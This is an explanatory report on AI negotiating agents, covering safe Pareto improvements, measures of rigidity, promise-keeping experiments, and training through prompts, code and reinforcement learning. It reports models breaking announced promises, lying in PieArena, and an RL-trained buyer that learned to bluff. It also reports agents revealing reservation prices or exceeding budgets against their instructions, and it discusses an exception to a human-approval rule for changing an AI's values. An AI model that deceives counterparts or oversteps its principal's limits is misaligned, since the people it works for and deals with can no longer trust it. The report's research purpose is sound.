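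The first test is enough for the results about renegotiation, since a buyer facing a seller that will hold firm anyway loses nothing by accepting the fallback. But both parties can pass it and still be worse off than if nobody had invented the fallback. DiGiovanni says some researchers consider the second test important, though the exact argument for it is less clear. The example suggests that a designer should take it seriously. The designer might satisfy it by setting the agent's price limit on the assumption that a clash will end in court, and only then adding the fallback.

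A counterpart might also refuse the fallback and demand more from anyone who offers it. The theorem assumes this won't happen, on the grounds that a counterpart that did this would lose access to the fallback. DiGiovanni mentions the objection that agents may avoid studying each other in detail, for fear of exploitation, and react only to simple facts such as whether the other uses fallbacks at all. A buyer's agent could then treat every seller that offers one as soft. An offer may also reveal information about the seller, since one that proposes to skip the court case might just be efficient or might have no money for lawyers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a later 2026 post that names signalling aggressiveness as one of three reasons an agent might expect to do better by opting out.

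### Choosing among several fallbacks

Parties that disagree about the price may also disagree about the fallback. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine adding an option to the Demand Game that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully if both delegates choose it. Like the original improvement, this option avoids war, but Aliceland would prefer the new one and Bobbesia would prefer the original. If each insists on its favourite, their demands conflict again.

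They suggest that a party can be tough about the desert and easy-going about the fallback. It could accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. It would still gain, because any improvement that removes the risk of war helps both countries. When the parties are in similar positions, a symmetric fallback may also be an obvious choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues' sets of acceptable outcomes also solve part of the problem, because two sets can overlap even when the parties have different favourites. But the parties may still fail to agree beyond the guaranteed minimum.

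A marketplace could avoid some of this by choosing the fallback for everyone. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study a principal that chooses a game for a group of agents without knowing which equilibrium they will reach. An operator in this position could require every agent on its platform to accept the same procedure for resolving clashes with little waste. It would still have to ensure that the procedure did not encourage agents to demand more.

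### Commitments that rule out a fallback

Agents could commit to incompatible demands before arranging a fallback, as in Schelling's crossing letters. In the agenda's example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. If an agent promises to back down after a clash, the other side could demand more. A fallback that keeps the demands and changes only how much harm the clash does is harder to exploit, but the successors can use it only if their instructions allow it.

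A rule made for good reasons can also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, no human could approve the surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and argues that this would add very little risk. The exception would still weaken a safeguard when nobody could check how the AI was using the exception, so developers might reasonably want to define it very narrowly.

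DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not think this is certain enough to rely on. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out such improvements, or fail to suggest a fallback when one would clearly help. As of April 2026, its researchers had found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, but they had not yet measured this systematically.

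The order of decisions may matter even for a simple business agent. Before either names a price, the buyer and seller of the machine can agree to stay out of court without knowing who will benefit more, and the agreement binds them to very little. Once the seller has locked its price at 180, the buyer may suspect that any fallback the seller proposes is part of the same tactic.

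## Measuring how rigid AI agents are and whether they keep commitments

In the machine sale so far, the seller's agent has held at 180 or given way as its designer intended. An agent built on a language model may be less predictable. It might gradually lower its price to 150 because the buyer's agent keeps asking, or stay at 180 after learning that the machine has a fault. It might also agree to sell at 150 and then sell the machine to another buyer who offers 170.

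A designer needs two measurements to catch these problems. One tracks how an agent's offers change during a negotiation and what makes them change. The other compares what the agent announced with what it then did.

### An index of rigidity

To measure how offers change, Shah and colleagues propose a Concession-Rigidity Index. They fit an S-shaped curve to an agent's offers, the same curve that a designer could use as a concession schedule, and calculate

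CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T).

Here T is the number of rounds, and a measures how abruptly the curve rises or falls. The term 1.32/|a| is the number of rounds in which the agent concedes at more than two thirds of its top speed. An index near 1 means the agent makes most of its concessions in a short burst, while an index near 0 means it concedes steadily throughout.

For example, suppose a buyer's agent raises its offer from 120 to 160 over ten rounds, with a = 0.66. Its fast stretch lasts two rounds, so its index is 0.8. The index would also be 0.8 if the offer rose from 139 to 141, or from 100 to 200, with the same timing, because it measures only how suddenly an agent concedes, regardless of the amount. If an agent never changes its offer, every value of a fits equally well, so the formula can't produce an index.

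In their results, Shah and colleagues instead describe the index as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an earlier offer. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of rigidity, but it can give a very different number. If the same buyer's agent rounds its prices to whole numbers, it repeats an offer only once in ten rounds and scores about 0.1. An appendix adds a version that counts all the time an agent spends conceding at more than a tenth of its top speed, which would give 0.45. The published scores are safest to use only for comparing negotiators within that paper.

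### Four small models selling a house

The comparison covers people and four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. In each negotiation, a seller who would accept $225,000 for a house met a buyer who would pay up to $235,000. Both knew the asking price of $240,000 and what similar houses nearby had sold for. The human results came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues. Each model bargained against a copy of itself 100 times. These are the results when the two sides could talk freely:

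| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's index | Seller's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

People usually split the surplus equally, while sellers built on two of the models sold at their reservation price, the lowest they would accept. The rigidity index does not explain this, since GPT-4o-mini's sellers scored slightly higher than the human sellers and still got none of the surplus. Some of the low prices may have resulted from sellers revealing their reservation price early, which those built on the other three models often did against their instructions.

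Shah and colleagues then varied each side's bargaining strength. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry, while a weak buyer lived in an apartment with new children and had no other house to consider. The models often did not adjust to these differences. With a full description of the house in the prompts, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 whether the buyer or the seller was stronger, and GPT-4.1-nano's was close to $235,000 in all six scenarios. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it was in the strong position.

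GPT-4.1-nano did adjust its rigidity, scoring 0.71 when strong and 0.54 when weak. But when the prompts left out the description of the house, the pattern reversed, with scores of 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak.

Some of this may come from the prompts. The prompts for the strong and the weak buyer both set a target of $225,000, which was also the seller's lowest price, so a buyer's agent that opened at that price and stayed there may have been following its instructions. Because copies of the same model played both sides, a low price could come from a stubborn buyer, a soft seller, or both.

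### Newer models and bargaining strength

Newer models can respond strongly to bargaining strength when it appears as a number. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer that privately knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a seller. Both agents knew how much value each side lost with every round of delay. These rates accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus, and the model's capability, the type of buyer and who went first accounted for the rest.

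The agents in the house sale had much less information to use. The weak buyer's prompt described a family that needed to move soon, but the seller's agent never saw that prompt and could not take advantage of the buyer's hurry unless the buyer's agent mentioned it. So the two results do not really conflict, even apart from the difference in models.

However, the delay rates were only text given to the agents. A principal that badly needs a quick deal can still instruct its agent to bargain as though it lost nothing by waiting. In the experiment, the researchers told the other agent the rate, and it had no reason to doubt them, but a real counterpart would have to decide whether to believe the rate it was given.

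Models that negotiated for more rounds did not necessarily bargain harder. In theory, these negotiations should have ended after 1.25 rounds on average. GPT-5.2 took 2.68 rounds against a copy of itself, Gemini 3 Pro took 3.31 and Qwen3-Max took 3.75. But when selling to the other companies' best models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%.

The most basic kind of rigidity is refusing a deal that is worse than no deal. Liang and Xu instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. In 19.2% of their negotiations, three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) still agreed to contracts that lost money for one side. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max never agreed to such contracts.

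*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found similar discipline in 13 models that played cases from a business-school negotiation course. Nine respected their walk-away limits at least 99% of the time, and the lowest rate was 95.0%, for ERNIE 4.5. But the study started with 326 models and screened out any that did not reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed, so a designer who picks a cheap model without similar screening can't assume the same result.

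### Whether language models give away too much

In one of the PieArena cases, business students sold a property to an agent built on GPT-5. Only the price was negotiable, and GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 deals. The students always played the seller, so the role may account for some of GPT-5's advantage. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students played both roles and took 53.8%, which was not significantly different from an equal split. These results make it hard to argue that language models are bound to be soft negotiators, but it is unclear from them whether GPT-5 got its larger share of the property deals by holding firm or by opening well.

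*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared three kinds of player in the same multiplayer bargaining games: 216 people, several leading language models, and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which use probability theory to update their beliefs. The language models made cautious proposals that offered concessions, and other language models usually accepted them. People proposed trades that fitted norms of fairness, and other people rejected these more often. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that often failed, but they still gained the most.

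People negotiating with people earned about as much as language models negotiating with language models. A company that tests its agent only against other language models could therefore miss a tendency to concede too much, because the other models would concede just as much.

An agent can also do worse by responding to what it learns. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Results were scored on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

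The seller's agent had understood the list, since its written reasoning usually named the buyer's priorities correctly. But it mostly used this knowledge to give the buyer what the buyer wanted, without asking for much in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. When both sides had the lists, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient.

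The final price also depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A counterpart could presumably exploit this by opening with an extreme number, which takes no effort and conveys very little information.

Tone is separate from concessions. In MIT's competition, which ran 182,812 negotiations between agents with prompts written by 286 people, agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and created more value when there were several issues to trade. The ruthless entrant whose counterparts kept walking away fits the same pattern.

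### Promises assigned to a model

To test whether an agent keeps its word, an experimenter has to record an announcement and then give the agent a chance to act differently. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way in six games. Each model received the rules of a game, an action it had supposedly announced, and the other players' announcements, then chose its real action in private.

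One of the games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. In a group of five, a diner who announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one gets a meal worth 5 more and pays only 1.20 more. The other four pay an extra 4.80 between them.

On average, the models broke 56.6% of the assigned promises. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash broke the most, at 68.2%. GPT-5 broke 63.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 56.6%.

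These figures may overstate how treacherous the models are, because the researchers tested every possible announcement, including many that no sensible player would make. In the Public Goods game, each player puts between 0 and 5 tokens into a shared pool, and players do best by keeping all their own tokens, whatever the others do. A model that always contributed nothing would break its promise for five of the six possible announcements, or 83% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all scored 83%. They may have chosen the best action based on the rules and ignored an announcement they had never made.

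Breaking a promise does not always hurt anyone. In the Weakest Link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so if one player announces that it will make no effort, another that promised to work hard would waste its effort by doing so. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time on average when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. A counterpart should probably worry more about the second kind of broken promise, even though it was less frequent.

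Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, more than half the explanations showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking its word. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, though, so a model could have noticed without mentioning it.

### Announcements the models chose themselves

A later experiment avoided the problem of assigned promises. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a group of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Afterwards, the agents saw what the others had done and rated how much they trusted them.

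How often a model did what it announced depended heavily on the game. The table shows the share of announcements that each model broke when it played with copies of itself.

| Model | A game with few broken | A game with many broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, Weakest Link | 61.9%, Volunteer's Dilemma |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, Weakest Link | 96.7%, Diner's Dilemma |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, Tragedy of the Commons | 98.6%, El Farol Bar |

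In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to accept a loss or everyone loses more. In the Tragedy of the Commons, a lake collapses if the players catch too many fish. In the El Farol Bar game, the bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go. With differences this large between games, a single honesty score for a model would be almost meaningless. A seller could not tell from Claude's perfect record in the Weakest Link game whether Claude would keep a promise about a price.

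In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had nearly always planned privately to do something other than what they announced. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned in advance to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. It mostly changed its plan after hearing the other agents. Designers might want to treat this as a different fault from planned deception.

Models that often broke their announcements were not always selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. All five copies of the model did this, so each earned 2.99 per round, close to the 3 that each player earns when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 broke about as many announcements, but its copies all ordered the expensive dish and each earned 2 per round.

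An agent can improve its record of keeping promises by promising less. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both usually began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive dish and ordered it. They kept all their promises and trusted each other more, but earned no more than before.

Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as mere talk. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

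The payoffs allow a rough check of this explanation. An agent earns 2 if all five order the expensive dish, but −1.80 if it alone orders the cheap one. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, the Llama agent must have ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, these figures rose to 47% and 55%, which fits the idea that the announcements influenced it. All these rates were far below the nearly 100% in its own groups, so the Llama agent was not just ordering the cheap dish out of habit.

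### An announcement is not a commitment

In both experiments, agents were instructed in their prompts to maximise their own payoffs and could break their announcements without penalty. Such messages, which game theorists call cheap talk, are not commitments.

The results therefore apply most directly to unsupported claims, such as a message from the seller's agent that 180 is its final price. Other evidence gives a counterpart little reason to trust such claims. In PieArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lie rate of 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in negotiations over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiating only over price leaves more room for stories that nobody can check.

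Models that broke their assigned promises might still keep a commitment backed by a deposit, or one that their principal had told them to honour. In the earlier experiments with contracts that changed the payoffs, most models cooperated. The prompts for the assigned promises also did not specify whether an announcement was binding. Those in the ten-round experiment described the final decision as the agent's "actual" and private choice, which may have suggested that the announcement did not count. These results do not show how much more honest the models would have been under a clear rule.

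### Steadier play and forgotten agreements

Cheap talk may still make an agent's behaviour steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four simple games for ten rounds each. One of the games, Snowdrift, has the same structure as Chicken. Without messages, the agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each could send a one-sentence message before acting, they switched 18.9% of the time.

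Most of this change came from two of the four models. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B mostly alternated between cooperating and defecting, switching more than 90% of the time. An agent that chose independently at random in each round would switch at most half the time. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only by 15 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Falcon 3 7B.

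Lorè and colleagues did not check whether the agents did what their messages said. By their measure, an agent that defected in every round would count as perfectly steady. But the agents cooperated more and earned more when they could talk, so the messages did not just make them repeat bad choices. Larger models may alternate less erratically to begin with, which would leave less for messages to correct.

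Agents can also break an agreement because they lose track of it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a limited supply of materials for their private projects. The agents were built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each pair discussed a plan and then placed their orders at the same time. If the orders exceeded the supply, neither agent earned anything. A model that judged the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of the 2,880 rounds.

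In some of these cases, the agent that had proposed a division worked out a new one from scratch when it placed its order, without mentioning its proposal. In others, it noticed a more profitable order after its partner had accepted the plan. The partner would see the same broken agreement either way. Reminding the agent what it agreed to might fix the first problem but probably not the second.

The same agents could be too rigid about a poor plan. In one test, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash full details of each other's projects. In 46.7% of cases, the pairs then repeated a poor division that they could have improved, compared with 23.1% when they had to find out these details by talking. Having the full details barely changed how often they abandoned agreements, which fell from 14.8% to 13.8%.

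### Telling stubbornness, responsiveness and gullibility apart

Companies release new models every few months, so a designer should test the agent that will negotiate, varying one influence at a time. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The messages had been moving the terms towards the seller, possibly through pressure, useful information or empty persuasion.

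Suppose a designer is testing the seller's agent in the machine sale. The agent knows both reservation prices and has instructions to aim for an even split, which is 150. It also knows that this buyer has no other supplier. A scripted buyer's agent makes the same offers in the same order every time, and the designer records the lowest price that the seller's agent offers or accepts. The script then changes as follows:

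1. **Numbers only.** The buyer sends its offers without any argument. This gives the price for comparison.
2. **Pressure.** The buyer repeats its demands, complains and threatens to leave. The seller's agent knows that the buyer has nowhere else to go, so the price should stay the same.
3. **Real information.** The buyer adds an inspection report that the agent can verify. It shows that the buyer will have to spend 30 on a new part, so the most it would now pay is 170. An even split is now 135.
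4. **Empty argument.** The buyer adds a passage of the same length and tone as the report, with nothing in it that would matter even if it were true. It might explain that successful sellers think about partnerships rather than prices.

Real agents will not fall into neat types, but the results could look like this:

| Agent | Numbers only | Pressure | Real information | Empty argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
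| Stubborn | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Responsive | 150 | 150 | 135 | 150 |
| Gullible | 150 | 150 | 135 | 135 |
| Easily pressured | 150 | 135 | 150 | 150 |

The designer needs to try both the inspection report and pressure, because the report alone would not separate the responsive agent from the gullible one, and pressure alone would not separate it from the stubborn one. A principal that has deliberately bound its agent to a price would want the results in the top row.

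The designer should also include good news for the seller, such as a verified report that raises the buyer's maximum price to 230. An agent that aims for an even split should then ask for 165. If it lowers its price instead, it may be reacting to the mere presence of a long document. An unverified claim about a fault needs a separate test, because the claim could be true and some caution would be reasonable.

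Two more variations follow from the experiments with other models. Changing only the buyer's first offer would show whether the agent lets an arbitrary number set the price, as Qwen3-235B seemed to do in the car sale. Sending the inspection report together with threats would show whether an agent under pressure still weighs evidence properly. The designer should start each run in a new conversation and repeat each version often enough to tell a real difference from the model's random variation.

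A test of promise-keeping can begin where the price test ends, with the agent having agreed to sell at 150. Before delivery, a second buyer offers 170. The designer can then vary three things separately: whether the agent's instructions say that agreements are binding, whether the agent sees the agreement when it decides, and whether breaking it carries a penalty of 30. If a clear rule stops the agent from switching buyers, the original instructions were too vague. If seeing the agreement stops it, the agent had probably lost track of the deal. If only the penalty stops it, the agent is weighing the gain of 20 against the penalty, and it would switch to a third buyer who offered 190, a gain of 40.

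## Building a chosen degree of rigidity into an agent

Suppose the tests show that the seller's agent lowers its price from 150 to 135 whenever the buyer's agent complains. The seller wants it to hold at 150 unless it learns something that changes what the deal is worth. The designer can put this rule in the prompt, enforce part of it with code outside the model, or train the model to follow it. Training changes the agent the most, but code gives the strictest guarantee.

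### Instructions in the prompt

A prompt can set a price limit, a target and a manner, but the model still decides how these apply to each new message. Sometimes it exceeds the limit. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested buyers that had a private budget. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget 15.6% of the time and Qwen3-30B 10.4% of the time, though GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort never did. A model can also treat the limit as a target. In one negotiation, the Qwen buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $50 and offered the full $56 on its second turn.

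A rule of conduct is harder to convey than a number. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) prompted an untrained model to play a strategy similar to tit for tat. The model did so in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in two games about dividing items.

A prompt can also tell the agent how to judge a deal. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, built AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets in which a buyer may face a monopolist, for example, or a seller with a bad reputation. They score the buyer with a formula called MERIT:

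score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × match.

The surplus share is the buyer's part of the surplus. The price reduction is the fraction of the gap between the seller's opening demand and the seller's cost that the buyer removed by bargaining. The match measures how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted. The weights come from a survey in which 180 people compared pairs of negotiations and chose the better one.

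When Oh and colleagues gave agents this formula as feedback, the agents began to estimate the seller's cost from its concessions and calculate what each price would be worth. Across six models buying a single product from DeepSeek-V3.2, the average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75, while the share of successful deals stayed at about 96%. The agents had an advantage because they were scored with the same formula they had been given, but a separate language model also preferred most of these negotiations.

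For a designer who wants a firm buyer, a drawback of the formula is that its feedback encourages the agent to close the deal at almost any price. If the seller of the machine opens at 220, buying at 150 scores 2.13 and not buying scores zero. Buying at 200 gains the buyer nothing but still scores 1.25, mainly because the buyer gets the right machine.

### A price limit in code

Code can check each offer before it reaches the other side. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, every turn contained private reasoning, a message and an action in a fixed format, such as an offer to buy at $35. A program read the seller's actions and blocked any sale below cost. If the code sets a floor of 150, the seller's agent cannot sell the machine for 140, however persuasive the buyer's agent is.

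In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small model to sell for profit to an untrained buyer whose highest acceptable price appeared only in its prompt. After one version of the training, the average price was above the buyer's limit. A ceiling in code would have stopped the buyer from making any purchase at a loss.

But the agent can still bargain badly within the limit. In a negotiation from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller accepts $19.00 for an item that cost it $18.75, a sale that a price floor at cost would allow. It never contacts another buyer who would have paid up to $40.11.

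The check also covers only what the program reads. The agent could enter a price of 150 in the action while promising a refund of 20 in the message. To prevent this, the designer could have the code write the final contract from the checked terms alone and show the counterpart that nothing else is binding.

Code can fix the whole sequence of offers as well as the limit. Oh and colleagues tested a method in which a program raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from half its budget to all of it, while a language model writes the messages. In single-product markets with the DeepSeek seller, these buyers closed 36% of deals, while models that chose their own offers closed 96%. Patient sellers kept talking without reaching a deal, and impatient ones left before the offer had risen far enough. Still, the schedule gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash their best scores. Gemini closed 77% of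 its deals this way and scored 2.12, compared with 2.00 with the MERIT feedback.

A fixed limit can also go out of date. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) describe entering a rule-based agent called Milton in a live bargaining competition in August 2026. They tried capping its demands at the level the three leading agents used, about 57% of the total for a first offer. Milton then closed deals in 3.8 rounds instead of 4.5 but gained no measurable extra money, so they dropped the cap. Over 18 hours, the same opponents' acceptance of Milton's near-equal offers fell from 45% to 33%, so a limit that worked at the start could have been wrong within a day.

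Programs can also fail to enforce a rule without anyone noticing. For about 32 hours, a programming error kept one of Milton's negotiation settings from taking effect, and the agent used randomly chosen settings intended for test agents. Galat and Rizoiu found the error by comparing the agent's behavior with its intended design. They then wrote a script that replays recorded situations through the live system and checks the result, which seems a sensible precaution for any price limit.

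### Fine-tuning on chosen negotiations

Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself so that it imitates chosen examples. Oh and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on negotiations that people had preferred. The training made the model more likely to produce the preferred buyer's reasoning, message and action at each of the buyer's turns, given the conversation so far.

The share of successful deals rose from 65% to 93% when several products were on offer, but only from 89.3% to 89.6% when there was one. The training seems to have helped the model more with choosing among products than with haggling over price. The model kept its advantage in markets outside its training data and with a seller it had not encountered before.

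A designer could train an agent on example negotiations to teach habits such as opening high, conceding slowly or asking for something in return. This doesn't set a strict limit, since the examples only make some behaviour more likely. The agent may also copy the wrong feature of an example. If the sellers in the training data hold their price only in short conversations, the agent may learn to give way in long ones. And if almost every example ends in a deal, the agent has few cases to learn from in which refusing was right.

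### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent negotiates many times and the training makes whatever earned more reward more likely. The designer chooses the reward and the agent finds the tactics. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B buyer with this reward for a completed deal:

reward = (budget − price)/|budget − seller's cost|.

The buyer got a reward of 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. Some training cases had a budget below the seller's cost, so any deal brought a negative reward and the buyer could learn when to walk away.

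In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open much lower. By round 20 it was opening so low that the seller often left. It then raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. From round 30 it lowered them again but kept the seller talking for longer, and about 90% of negotiations ended in a deal. Offers above budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%. This is close to a guarantee, but a company making 10,000 purchases could still expect about ten such offers, so a budget check in code would be worth keeping.

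The reward did not include honesty, and the buyer learned to bluff. With the same budget of $56, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, claiming it could go no higher. The seller accepted. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a similar side effect when they trained agents for profit. On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained buyer's honesty fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72.

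### Why the training partners decide the outcome

The same reward can produce a firm agent or a soft one, depending on its training partners. In the Chicken version of the machine sale, suppose the seller's agent receives its share of the surplus as reward and can either hold at 180 or yield.

| Training partner | Reward for holding | Reward for yielding | What the seller's agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
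| Buyer that always holds at 120 | 0 | 20 | To yield |
| Buyer that always yields | 80 | 50 | To hold |

With the yielding buyer, training would work like this:

1. The agent starts by holding half the time, so its average reward is 65.
2. Holding earns 15 more than this average and yielding earns 15 less.
3. The training therefore makes holding more likely, which raises the average.
4. After many repetitions, the agent almost always holds.

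With the stubborn buyer, the average starts at 10. Yielding beats it by 10, and the agent learns to give way.

Now suppose another company has trained a buyer's agent with yielding sellers, and it has also learned to hold firm. Each agent earned 80 in almost every test, but when the two meet, they earn nothing. Neither has ever faced a partner that wouldn't yield, so neither has had a reason to learn how to respond to one.

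Mixing the training partners has limited benefit. If the agent must choose one action for everyone, it learns to hold when fewer than 60% of its partners are stubborn and to yield when more are. An agent that can observe its partner during the negotiation can do better by holding first and yielding only if the buyer does not move. With half the partners stubborn, and ignoring any cost of delay, it earns 50 on average, compared with 40 for always holding and 35 for always yielding. But a buyer's agent that trained with this adaptive seller would learn to hold every time, and the seller would then earn 20.

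Experiments with language models show similar effects. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model as a buyer against an untrained seller. In the condition it trained for, the price fell by about 45% of the surplus. Training only the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. When they trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices mostly moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an equal split. In some conditions, the two sides together lost up to 14% of the surplus compared with untrained agents, partly because they closed fewer deals.

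Liu and colleagues' buyer also did best with the kind of partner it had trained with. With a seller built on the original Qwen model, it closed 92% of negotiations and took 84% of the surplus in its deals. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it closed only 75%, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much on average as the GPT-5.4 buyer, so it gained from holding out despite the lost deals, but the two sides together lost more of the surplus.

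### Partners that are still learning

So far we have assumed that the partner's behaviour is fixed. If the partner is also learning, an agent can try to influence what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Suppose the buyer's agent currently holds but is still training, and the seller expects to make 100 sales to it. Yielding every time earns the seller 20 per sale, or 2,000 in total. Holding earns nothing until the buyer's agent learns to yield, then 80 per sale. Holding is better if the buyer's agent learns to yield after fewer than 75 sales.

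Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings as if its partner's were fixed. A LOLA agent predicts its partner's next learning step and adjusts its settings to account for how its own behaviour would affect that step. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary learners end up defecting.

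However, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) found in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that LOLA agents can be "arrogant". They imagine two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem, who each prefer to pedal forwards but both lose if they push against each other. Two ordinary learners settle where their pushes add up to 1. Two LOLA agents each push harder because they expect the other to give way. With a learning rate of 0.1, their pushes add up to 1.33 and both do worse. This is much like a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both holding out because each expects the other to yield. *COLA* (2022) explains that LOLA assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher and colleagues solve this by reducing the shaping when it works against a stable outcome.

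Later methods let an agent learn the long-term effects of its behaviour by trial and error, without a formula for the partner's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The ordinary learner updated every 20 rounds and the shaping agent every 100, so the shaping agent could learn from how its partner had changed between updates. In repeated Chicken, two ordinary learners averaged 2 each, because either could end up as the one that swerved. A shaping agent earned 2.98 and its partner 1.01. The shaping agent stopped swerving early in training, and its partner learned to give way as if facing a binding commitment.

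Shaping can also support reciprocity. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the usual training signal. The term favours moves that help the partner if the agent has done better than expected in recent rounds, and moves that hurt the partner if it has done worse. They tested it in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two agents discuss how to divide coins that are worth more to one of them.

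| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained only on their own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and own-reward agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and own-reward agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

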